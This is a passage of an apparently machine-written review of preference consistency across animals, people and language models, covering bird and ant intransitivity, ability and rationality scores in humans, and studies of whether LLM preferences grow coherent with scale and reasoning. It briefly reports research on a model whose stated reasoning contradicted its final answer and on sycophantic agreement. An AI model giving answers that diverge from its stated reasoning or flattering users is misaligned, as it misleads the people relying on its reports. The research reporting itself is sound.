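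The evidence for real cycles is weaker. Only five birds chose C over A more than half the time, and none did so significantly after correcting for the number of tests. The birds' rankings could also have changed from visit to visit, a possibility we can check with the triangle inequality. The average rates give 0.71 + 0.82 − 0.48 = 1.05, barely above the limit of 1. Eight birds exceeded the limit, mostly by amounts that could be chance, but one reached 1.30, about three standard errors above the limit. Changing rankings can't easily explain that bird's choices. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered more than 20 other studies of intransitivity in people and animals and concluded that they lacked unambiguous evidence for it. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) also describes violations as relatively scarce, and recommends reporting the share of intransitive triples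 with any ranking.

Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, offered bees artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. Some bees chose intransitively. The choices of another 12 bees fitted both a rule that values each flower separately and one that compares flowers with each other, so consistent choices did not reveal which rule a bee was using.

Adding a third option can also change an animal's preference between the first two. Bateson and colleagues (2002) describe an experiment in which rufous hummingbirds chose between artificial flowers whose nectar varied by different amounts. With two flowers, the birds avoided the more variable one, but with three, they preferred the one with the middle level of variability. All four birds tested both ways chose that middle flower more often with three options than with two.

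This is harder to explain than a cycle in the totals. If a bird ranks the flowers afresh on every visit and takes the best one available, adding a new flower cannot make an old one more popular, however the bird's rankings vary between visits.

### Hungry birds choose differently

A person can prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterwards without being inconsistent, because their hunger has changed. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) argues that many animal experiments change hunger by accident. People can read about a new option, but an animal has to eat it to learn about it, and animals given different sets of options end up eating different amounts of food.

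They tested this with starlings choosing between five units of food after 10 seconds and two units after 4 seconds. In training, the birds were also offered a decoy that was clearly worse than the other options, either five units after 20 seconds or one unit after 4 seconds. Birds trained with the one-unit decoy therefore ate less. They also tended to choose the larger, slower meal more often, as if the decoy had changed that meal's value.

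When the researchers removed the decoys and gave the birds extra food to copy the decoys' effect on intake, the birds' preferences shifted in the same way. When they kept the decoys but equalized intake, they found no shift. Whether the decoy was present at the moment of choice also made no detectable difference. Each of the two groups trained with decoys had only six birds, so the failure to find a shift would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing alongside the experiment without decoys, where changing food intake was enough to change the birds' choices.

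Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger could explain another hummingbird experiment. The decoy flower yielded 59.5 joules per second, compared with 81.9 and 92.0 for the other two. Birds that sometimes visited the decoy would have taken in less energy, which could have strengthened their preference for the richest flower. The researchers don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency. Hunger is not an obvious explanation for Waite's result, because he varied the order of the three tests and all 12 jays still had the same first two preferences. But the jays collected different numbers of raisins in each test, so hunger could have played some part.

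Hunger can also affect how consistently an animal chooses. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) found cycles in monkeys' food choices when they were full, and more consistent choices when they were hungry. The monkeys were no less intelligent when full, but they may have cared less about which food they got, so a low consistency score can reflect weak motivation.

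### How the best choices can form a cycle

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal can choose intransitively while maximizing its fitness. A 2014 model by McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Houston gives a similar result for an animal that gathers food as fast as it can. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that foods take different amounts of time to handle, so the best choice now depends on what else might be available later.

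For example, suppose an animal finds two fruits at a time, with no other food nearby and enough time to eat both. While it eats one, the other may disappear, perhaps because a rival takes it.

| Fruit | Units of food | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 5 |

1. If the animal finds A and B, whichever it leaves will be gone by the time it has finished the other. It should take A, which has more food.
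2. If it finds B and C, it again gets only one of them. It should take B.
3. If it finds A and C, starting with A means losing C and getting 30 units. Starting with C takes only four minutes, so A is still there afterwards and the animal gets 40 units. It should take C.

The animal takes fruit A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no other choices would get it more food. It consistently prefers more food to less. The cycle appears only because the experimenter treats the fruit the animal takes first as the one it prefers.

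Trimmer says in BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* that people have assumed such behavior is not optimal. But showing that a cycle can be optimal doesn't establish that a particular animal's cycle is optimal. In the jay experiment, Waite replaced the raisins after each visit, so the option a bird left behind did not disappear. The model could explain the jays' choices only if the birds were applying a rule suited to the wild.

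### Worms, slime molds and ant colonies

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) found that its choices satisfied GARP. GARP is a stricter test than transitivity between pairs of foods because it also accounts for how much of each food the worm gets. Many simple animals pass the pairwise test. When male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, their choices formed a complete ranking. Random choices would have produced cycles in about 30 of the 120 possible triples of strains.

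The same species of worm can also have cyclic preferences. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), worms preferred the odor of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers traced the cycle to interactions between odors inside single sensory neurons, and ruled out the explanation that different worms had different rankings. The result shows that a worm's consistency depends on what it is choosing between, but not how common cycles are, because the researchers had searched for doses that would produce one.

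The slime mold *Physarum* is a single cell with no neurons. Its choices between pairs of foods are transitive, but Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported that its preferences change when more foods are available, a result described in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011). According to *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023), it reliably picks the better of two options that differ in one way, and to do so it usually only has to move toward or away from something.

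Ant colonies can be more consistent than single ants. When a colony needs a new nest, scouts search for sites and recruit other ants to the ones they accept. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which decoys and large numbers of options impaired the choices of single ants but not of colonies. Colonies also did better than single ants on a difficult comparison, but worse on an easy one.

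An ant colony can choose well even if no ant compares two nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (2014) describes a model in which each scout either accepts a nest or keeps searching. Suppose scouts find a good nest and a mediocre one equally often, and accept the good one 80 percent of the time and the mediocre one 40 percent of the time. The good nest then starts with twice as many recruiters, and the ants they recruit increase the difference. Adding a poor third nest may slow the search, but it doesn't change how scouts judge the other two, so the good nest keeps its initial two-to-one advantage. But recruitment alone doesn't guarantee consistency. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that only in some situations are ant colonies immune to changes in preference when another option is added.

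### What consistency is evidence of

Any chooser that gives each option a fixed score, without considering the alternatives, will have transitive preferences. The score can be as simple as the concentration of sugar, which an organism can follow without a brain. Comparing options feature by feature takes more processing, but it can produce cycles and decoy effects. Consistency is therefore better evidence of how a chooser evaluates its options than of how intelligent it is. Inconsistency is equally poor evidence that a chooser is unsophisticated. For example, a jay that survives the winter by retrieving thousands of food items it has hidden can fail a consistency test that a slime mold passes.

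The rhesus monkeys' choices are better evidence of sophistication because they showed more than a consistent ranking. The monkeys traded one drink for another at rates that predicted their choices between new bundles. Those rates also changed sensibly with the monkeys' needs. After drinking a lot of grape juice, they would give up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice.

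## Are more able people more consistent?

Although consistency is a poor guide to intelligence across species, people with more education and higher test scores tend to choose somewhat more consistently than others doing the same task. It is harder to tell whether ability changes what people prefer or only how often they make mistakes.

### A test of the Dutch public

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. The study used the two-account task from the earlier Berkeley experiment, with 25 budgets instead of 50, and paid each person for one of their choices.

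The average CCEI was 0.881. The researchers also estimated how scores differed between groups, holding other characteristics constant. One point in the table is 0.01 on the CCEI.

| Comparison | Difference in CCEI |
|---|---|
| High education over low education | 2.6 points |
| Highest income group over lowest | 3.3 points |
| Men over women | 2.4 points |
| Under 35 over 65 and older | 5.1 points |

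Together, the characteristics in the analysis, including occupation and family, accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores, so most of the variation was between people with similar backgrounds.

A person can make wasteful choices and still have a high CCEI, so Choi and colleagues added a stricter test. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, so buying 80 units in account A and 20 in account B gives the same gamble as buying 20 in A and 80 in B. For each choice, the researchers added a mirror image to the person's data, with the prices and quantities swapped between the accounts. Anyone who bought fewer units in the cheaper account then contradicted their own mirrored choice.

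The average score fell to 0.733 on this stricter test, partly because twice as many choices create more chances for contradiction. The gap between people with high and low education grew to 6 points, while the gaps by sex and income shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Education seems to matter more for avoiding plainly bad choices than for consistency alone.

### Consistency and wealth

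Choi and colleagues then compared each household's wealth with the score of the person who handled its finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 percent more wealth, among households with similar incomes, education, ages, occupations and family structures. The margin of error on that estimate is wide, from roughly 3 to 33 percent. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 15 and 19 percent.

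Consistent people might be richer for reasons unrelated to how well they make decisions, and the researchers tested several of these:

- They might have earned more in the past, but adding household income from 2004 and 2006 barely changed the estimate.
- They might have different attitudes to risk or be more conscientious. Controlling for both left the link intact.
- They might save more because they expect to live longer. Controlling for people's estimates of their chance of reaching 80 made almost no difference.

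Consistency was not just a stand-in for test-taking ability either. Some of the panel had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the respondent has to give the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct one is 5 cents. Scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.19 with the CCEI. Each extra correct answer went with about 12 percent more wealth. Accounting for test scores somewhat weakened the link between consistency and wealth but did not remove it.

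These controls make the obvious alternative explanations less likely, but they can't show the direction of causation, since managing savings could give people practice at this kind of choice. Buying more of the expensive account wastes money, so it is odd that the mirror-image score did not help to predict wealth once the ordinary CCEI was included. The researchers suggest that the stricter score is a noisier measure of the same ability.

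### Errors that look like preferences

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company. The trainees chose repeatedly between a fixed lottery and a sure payment that rose with each question. Someone who switches to the sure payment should not switch back when it gets larger, so the researchers counted trainees as consistent if they switched at most once. They used a similar test for choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones.

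Trainees in the top quarter on a nonverbal IQ test were about 25 percent more likely to be consistent about risk than those in the bottom quarter, and about 15 percent more likely to be consistent about delay. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for schooling, age, race, sex, income and personality. Trainees with higher scores were also more patient, more willing to take gambles with good odds, and more likely to stay in the job. Burks and colleagues suggest that less able people avoid complicated options because they perceive the value of those options less clearly.

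In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) object that random errors can produce a false link between ability and attitudes to risk. They used two lists of ten choices between a safe gamble and a risky one. Each gamble had two equally likely payoffs. In one list, the safe gamble paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the risky one paid 5 crowns or a prize that rose from 60 to 220. In the other, the safe gamble paid 25 or 45, and the risky one paid 5 or a prize that rose from 40 to 215.

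Suppose two people are equally cautious, and both value x crowns at x to the power 0.75. If they make no errors, they choose the safe gamble 3 times on the 30/50 list and 6 times on the 25/45 list. Now suppose one of them chooses by coin flip on a share e of the rows. If a careful person makes s safe choices, the careless one will make, on average,

$$s\left(1-\frac{e}{2}\right)+(10-s)\frac{e}{2}=s+e(5-s)$$

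Errors therefore pull the count toward 5, the middle of the list. The table shows the result when e is 0.4.

| List | Safe choices, careful person | Safe choices, careless person |
|---|---|---|
| 30/50 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 25/45 | 6 | 5.6 |

The careless person looks more cautious than the careful one on the 30/50 list and less cautious on the 25/45 list, although their preferences are identical.

Andersson and colleagues found this pattern in a sample of the Danish public. Among 905 people who completed both lists about a year apart, scores on a 20-question reasoning test had a correlation of −0.12 with the number of safe choices on the 30/50 list and 0.08 on the 25/45 list. A researcher who used only the 30/50 list could have concluded that more able people take more risks, while one who used only the 25/45 list could have concluded the opposite.

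The researchers then fitted a model to both lists to estimate people's risk aversion and how noisy their choices were. When they assumed that everyone's choices were equally noisy, people with higher test scores seemed slightly less risk averse. This difference halved and was no longer significant when they let noise vary with ability. Ability did predict noise, which fell by about 4 percent of its average level with each extra correct answer on the reasoning test.

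Andersson and colleagues argue that the lists used by Burks and colleagues, and in similar studies, were lopsided, which casts doubt on what Burks and colleagues found about attitudes to risk. The argument could also apply to the results on patience, although Andersson and colleagues did not test choices about delay. It does not undermine the finding that able trainees were more consistent, which we would expect if they made fewer errors.

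### Childhood and old age

Consistency improves early in life. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry gave eleven lists of snacks to 31 second graders (aged about 7), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 economics undergraduates (about 21). Each list offered several combinations of bags of chips and boxes of juice. Participants picked one combination from each list and received one of their picks.

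| Group | Average GARP violations | Share with none |
|---|---|---|
| Age 7 | 4.3 | 26% |
| Age 11 | 2.1 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% |
| Random choice* | 8.3 | 2% |

*Simulated choosers who picked each option as often as the participants did.

Even the 7-year-olds did much better than chance, and the 11-year-olds did about as well as the undergraduates. Harbaugh and colleagues found no correlation between mathematical ability and consistency. They warn that a harder test might show further improvement after age 11. They had planned to compare the children with economics faculty and graduate students, but most of these knew the theory and recognized the test, so they gave up the snacks they wanted and took all chips or all juice to avoid embarrassing violations.

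Consistency seems to fall later in life. In the Dutch panel, people aged 50 to 64 scored about 5 points lower than people under 35, and people over 65 did no worse than those aged 50 to 64. Because the researchers tested everyone at about the same time, the gap could reflect differences between generations, such as experience with computers, as well as aging. Andersson and colleagues also found noisier choices among older Danes. In their model, being 40 years older increased noise by about half its average level.

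There is little direct evidence for the obvious explanation, cognitive decline. *Aging and loss decision making* found no significant correlations between older adults' scores in five areas of cognition and either their attitudes to uncertainty or the strategies they used to choose. Each comparison included only a few dozen people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. It also did not measure how consistent people's choices were with GARP.

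### Does schooling make people more consistent?

More educated people might be more consistent because of what they learned, or because consistent people stay in school longer. Two studies separated these explanations and reached different conclusions.

*The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2018) studied a program in Malawi that gave randomly selected girls in secondary school a year of financial support. The program reduced absence and dropout and raised exam scores. Four years later, the girls it had supported made more consistent choices than those who had not been selected, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for changes in cognitive skills.

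*Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce, 2019) tests whether more schooling improves people's choices about risk. England raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, so people born just after the cutoff date had to stay in school longer than people born just before it. The reform increased education and income, but decades later the researchers found no effect on the quality of people's choices about risk.

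Several differences could explain the conflict. The Malawian women were still young when they were tested, while any benefit to the English students had decades to fade. The programs also affected different people, since the English reform added schooling only for students who would otherwise have left at 15. Extra schooling can improve consistency, but we can't assume that it usually does.

Experience outside school may matter too. In a field experiment at a sports card show, John List and Daniel Millimet found that trading cards made people more consistent in a separate set of choices. Some participants did not follow their assigned treatment, so the researchers could only put bounds on the size of the effect.

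### Scarcity and fatigue

If consistency depends on concentration, it should fall when people are short of money or tired. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned low-income Americans to take a survey shortly before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday did no worse on cognitive tests and made choices of similar quality. They were more eager for immediate money, which makes sense when cash is short. But the days before payday are a mild form of scarcity, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of long-term poverty.

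Fatigue may have a clearer effect. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, gave one group 60 to 90 minutes of demanding mental work while another group watched relaxing videos. Fatigue made people's measured preferences less stable, but it did not make people more cautious or more daring on average. This resembles the Danish result, in which ability was related to the noise in people's choices and not to their attitudes to risk.

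### How strong is the link?

A weak correlation between ability and consistency could mean that the two are barely related, or that the scores are poor measures of a person. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) checked how well people's scores on one set of choices matched their scores on another. Their measure of reliability is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from stable differences between people and 0 when none of it does.

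In an experiment where 148 people divided money with their best friend, the reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52 when people repeated the task in the same format, and about 0.4 between different formats. Splitting the Dutch panel's choices into two halves gave a reliability of 0.50, and doing the same for the earlier Berkeley participants gave only 0.26. By the standard that Nitsch and colleagues adopt, good reliability starts at 0.75.

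They attribute the low figures mainly to people having similar scores. If stable differences between people and random error both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability is 0.5. If the differences between people were twice as large, the same error would give a reliability of 0.8. This may be why the score worked better in the varied Dutch panel than among students and staff at one university.

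As with the supermarket scores, low reliability makes the observed correlation smaller than the real one. If the CCEI and the Cognitive Reflection Test both had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.19 would imply a correlation of about 0.39 between the underlying traits. That would be moderate, but other samples suggest a weaker relationship. Chen and colleagues found no significant relationship between the CCEI and a seven-question IQ test among the Chinese supermarket customers. However, customers with higher IQ scores did better on a stricter test that also penalized plainly wasteful choices, much as educated people did in the Netherlands.

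Random error probably explains much of the link, since ability predicted noise in the Danish study and the truck drivers' inconsistencies look like mistakes. But a general tendency to make random errors can't explain all of it. Some of the Dutch panel had also taken part in another experiment that estimated how often each person chose at random, and this estimate had a correlation of only 0.18 with the CCEI. If both scores measured the same tendency with a reliability of 0.5, the correlation should have been about 0.5. People may make more errors in some tasks than in others, or the CCEI may also reflect real changes in what they want. No study has measured how much of the link comes from error and how much from real changes, because Birnbaum's method for separating them requires repeated questions, which the budget experiments rarely include.

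## Do language models grow more coherent with scale, training and reasoning?

The language models that researchers have tested vary widely in ability, so any link between ability and consistency should be easier to see in them than in people. Large comparisons have found such a link, but the more capable models also tend to be bigger, to have had more training and to reason before they answer, and any of these could be the cause.

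### The evidence for a rising trend

Mazeika and colleagues compared the coherence of the models they tested with the models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. Models with higher scores were more decisive, their fitted utilities predicted more of their held-out choices, and they produced fewer cycles. The February 2025 version of the paper reports a rate of cycles below 1 percent in the largest models, although the later version's figure for GPT-4o implies a rate of about 2.5 percent. Higher-scoring models also came closer to expected utility. For events such as elections, where a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, the error correlated at −0.68 with MMLU scores.

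In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues found the same trend in choices that the models then had to act on. They measured the capability of 20 models with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score, because many newer models score near the maximum on MMLU. Each model chose which question to answer from every pair in 20 sets of ten, which gives 2,400 triples to check for cycles. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Correlations with six other measures of capability, including release date, ranged from −0.64 to −0.82.

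The trend may level off among strong models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models on four topics. Each model's average accuracy on held-out choices was between 93.4 and 95.6 percent. The small Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which is many times larger, scored 93.4 percent. Either size no longer matters much at this level, or the test is too easy to separate these models.

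### What a cycle rate measures

Suppose a chooser ranks A above B and B above C, and follows this ranking with probability q in each choice. Its three choices form a cycle if it gets only the choice between A and C wrong, or if it gets only that choice right. The chance of a cycle is therefore

$$q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

The cycle rate is 25 percent for a chooser who answers at random (q = 0.5), 9 percent for one who follows the ranking 90 percent of the time, and about 1 percent for one who follows it 99 percent of the time. A model's cycle rate can thus fall from 9 percent to about 1 percent just because the model follows the same ranking more consistently.

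Decisiveness alone can't produce a low rate of cycles. Someone who flips a coin once for each pair and then sticks to the result is perfectly decisive, but a quarter of their triples will be cycles. A rate near 1 percent is therefore good evidence that a model has a ranking. The difference between a weak model at 9 percent and a strong one at 1 percent could be entirely due to noise. It could also be due to ties, since a chooser who is indifferent among three options has coherent preferences but will often produce cycles by picking at random.

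Position bias has the same effect, because a model that always answers "A" looks like one that flips a coin when researchers pool both orders of the options or randomize the order. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias on the questions, the correlation between cycles and capability weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, went from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant. The correlation for a separate set of choices between work tasks was only −0.25 after they removed the most biased models, which could easily be chance.

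Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because, they argue, a model whose choices depend on the position of the options is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair if we want to know how far to trust a model's choices. But these results don't show whether more capable models have more consistent rankings or are just less influenced by position.

Some of the apparent effect of capability could also be an effect of reasoning. The six least capable models in the study all answered without reasoning, while the six most capable all reasoned at least some of the time. The six models with the strongest position biases on the questions also answered without reasoning. Between two equally attractive questions, the average bias would make models that never reasoned pick the favored position 79 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other models.

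A fairer measure would compare the number of cycles in a model's choices with the number in choices simulated from its fitted ranking and noise. Extra cycles in the model's choices would be evidence against the ranking, and a trend in the excess would be harder to attribute to decisiveness.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need models that have the same training text and post-training and differ only in size. The seven Qwen 2.5 models that Mazeika and colleagues list, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, come closer to this than models from different companies and years. But developers often train the small models in a family on the output of larger ones, a process called distillation, so the small models may have learned differently.

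### Testing models with ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute the claim that coherence emerges with scale. They argue that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of outcomes, and that a better test is whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. Like the small-improvement test, their test makes an option slightly better. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

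They started with outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and left out those with no clearly better direction, such as a rise in the number of Hindus. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions by changing the strength of a single feature. A generator, for example, could range from poor to excellent in quality, but the number of generators had to stay the same. The seven versions form a ladder, with the original on the fourth rung.

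A poorly written ladder would make a coherent model look incoherent, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 audit all 146 ladders in three ways:

- It chose between every pair of rungs, in both orders. In 123 ladders it picked the better rung at least 95 percent of the time.
- It sorted the seven rungs, which the researchers had shuffled, from worst to best. It recovered the exact order for 109 ladders.
- It judged ten times whether each step changed only the intended feature. The researchers kept 124 ladders after this check, but only nine of them passed outright. The results for the other 115 were inconclusive.

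One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The researchers then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, asking each model about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order. This gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each rung, for every combination of ladder and statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next, and a model's monotonicity score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass.

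The table shows the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns give the percentage of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Score, no reasoning | Score, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
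| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

The average score across the study's 16 configurations was 59.5 percent. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. A model might therefore choose in a cycle, picking rung 5 over rung 4, rung 4 over some other statement, and that statement over rung 5.

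Reasoning raised the score at every size of GPT-5.4, most of all for Nano, which scored higher with reasoning than the full model did without it. Size had no consistent effect. Mini scored higher than the full model both with and without reasoning, and two much smaller models without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0 percent) and Ministral 3B (58.2 percent), scored about as high as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make small models more coherent than the models they learn from. They did not test this, and Nano's low score without reasoning would be some evidence against it if OpenAI distilled Nano too.

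### Does the ladder test punish small dips?

A single dip fails a curve, however small it is, so an occasional error can lower the score a great deal. Suppose a model has one ranking but departs from it in a share e of its comparisons, and that every rung of a ladder should beat the statement. The curve then passes only if all the departures are at the bottom of the ladder, which has a probability of

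$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} e^k(1-e)^{7-k}$$

GPT-4o's fitted utilities failed to predict 8 percent of its choices. With e set to 0.08, 61 percent of curves pass. If the statement belongs in the middle of the ladder, 66 percent do. The average score of 59.5 percent is therefore close to what we would expect from a model with a single ranking and the error rate that Mazeika and colleagues found. By the same arithmetic, reasoning cut Nano's error rate from about 21 percent to about 9 percent. (The calculation treats each comparison as a clear win or loss and assumes that errors are independent, so it is only a rough guide.)

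Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the objection and report less strict measures. They fitted each curve with the closest one that only rises or only falls, and on average the fitted curve accounted for 93 percent of the variation in win rates. Most dips were therefore small compared with the overall change. About 77 percent of curves had a significant upward trend. They also predicted held-out choices from the rung and the statement. On average, the predictions gave a higher probability to a win than to a loss 92 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when they shuffled the rung numbers.

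They conclude that models respond to improvements but lack the ordered preferences that coherence requires. The softer measures are equally consistent with ordered preferences and a modest error rate. To test which explanation is right, researchers could reword each rung several times without changing its meaning. Dips caused by wording should then average out, while a real inversion should persist.

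The score can also overstate coherence, because it counts flat curves as coherent. A model that picks the statement over all seven rungs produces such a curve. That choice is often right, since ending a famine matters more than even a much better kayak, but such an easy comparison is a weak test of the model. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score in the study and also the smallest share of upward trends.

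Flatter curves may also explain part of the gain from reasoning. The share of curves with an upward trend fell in all six models when they reasoned. Reasoning made Nano's held-out choices 9 percentage points easier to predict, but it also made them 6 points easier to predict when the rungs were shuffled, so most of the improvement did not depend on the order of the rungs.

Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average was 68 percent for ladders about life and species, 40 percent for religion and 38 percent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that simple noise would affect all subjects equally, and that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. But only one ladder covered religion and only three covered personal freedom, and noise isn't uniform, since choosers are less consistent when two options are close in value.

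### Reasoning and the axioms of expected utility

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the four conditions, or axioms, that together guarantee an expected utility function. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

- For completeness, a model compared the same two options in both orders and passed if it made the same choice each time.
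- For transitivity, it compared all three pairs in a triple. One triple consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death.
- For continuity, it chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with some probability and $10 otherwise. The probability rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, and the model passed if it switched to the gamble once and never switched back.
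- For independence, it passed if adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles left its preference between them unchanged.

Models satisfied the axioms more often with reasoning than without, across families and sizes. Prompting a model to act afraid or angry slightly lowered its scores, as did adding a signal for the emotion to its hidden states.

These tests measure more than preferences. The prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, so each question had a correct answer. For instance, the gamble in the continuity test is better than $20 exactly when the chance of $30 is above 50 percent. Reasoning can help a model do this calculation, which would raise its score even if it had no preferences about money. The completeness test largely measures position bias. The transitivity questions come closest to testing the model's own ranking,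 because they did not always include a goal.

The written reasoning also doesn't always determine the answer. Tak and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B, with no emotional prompt, had to choose between A, receiving $20, and B, receiving $30. It ended its reasoning by deciding to respond "Indifferent", because it could not receive money, but then answered B.

A controlled test of reasoning would use one model and one prompt, and change only whether the model reasons. Ajayi and colleagues come close, but they also prompted the reasoning models to take their time. The test would also need enough answers to each question to find the majority choice with and without reasoning. If reasoning only reduces noise, the majority choices should give the same ranking in both conditions. Mazeika remarks that exchange rates between lives moved closer to 1 when models reasoned, which suggests that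 the ranking can change too.

### Before and after post-training

A base model has had only its initial training on text. Post-training usually adds instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, and preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses, as *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) explains. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, and Wang and colleagues had no access to the base versions of the models they studied. Their results therefore can't show whether a model learns its ranking from human writing or from post-training.

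Ajayi and colleagues tested one base model, GLM-4.5, which scored 10.1 percent on the ladders. The post-trained version scored 79.5 percent without reasoning. The two scores may not be comparable, so the large gap between them may partly reflect how they were scored rather than the effect of post-training. The post-trained model replied with a letter at temperature 0, so its answers hardly varied and many of its win rates would have been exactly equal. The researchers scored the base model from its probabilities instead. If they used these directly as win rates, exact ties would almost never occur, and a nearly flat curve would fail because of tiny differences, since seven different numbers in random order rise steadily only once in 5,040 times.

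The other measures support this explanation. The base model had a significant upward trend in 87.4 percent of its curves, a larger share than in the post-trained version, and a steady curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in its win rates. The paper's appendix describes the base model's trend as running in the wrong direction, but the test for an upward trend contradicts this. The base model may have been about as sensitive to the rungs as the post-trained one.

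Base models can also fail a test because they don't follow the instructions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models as judges and found that the small base models could not do the judging task. The difference between the two versions therefore reflected both the ability to judge and any knowledge that post-training had added. A base model that continues a prompt instead of answering it would likewise look incoherent, whatever it had learned about the options.

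Base and instruction-tuned models also differ in prompt format, because a base model has no special format for a conversation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reduced this difference by giving both models the same phrasing. The base model already had the internal mechanism behind agreement with a user's stated opinion, and post-training strengthened it. Rankings of outcomes could develop in the same way, but this experiment did not test them.

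The effects of post-training may also differ between companies. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), instruction tuning made Llama much more willing, and Qwen slightly more willing, to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward the norms. These are changes in what the models favor, not in how coherent they are, but they are a reason not to assume that every company's post-training affects coherence in the same way.

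To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would test one base model and then retest it after each stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a similar design to study values. It applies several kinds of post-training to base models such as Qwen3-8B-Base and tests them on questions the training covered and questions it did not.

To test coherence, researchers could give every version of a model the same plain prompt, with the two options in both orders, and read the probabilities of the options' labels. They would first need to check that the base model picks obviously better options, such as $30 over $20. If its majority choices already form much the same ranking as the finished assistant's, post-training mainly makes the model more decisive. If the base model passes the check but its other choices form no ranking, the assistant's ranking must come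 from post-training.

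## Do a model's preferences survive changes of order, label and wording?

Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 as option A and a car as option B, and it answered "A". When they swapped the two options, it answered "A" again, so it chose the money the first time and the car the second.

### Letters and positions

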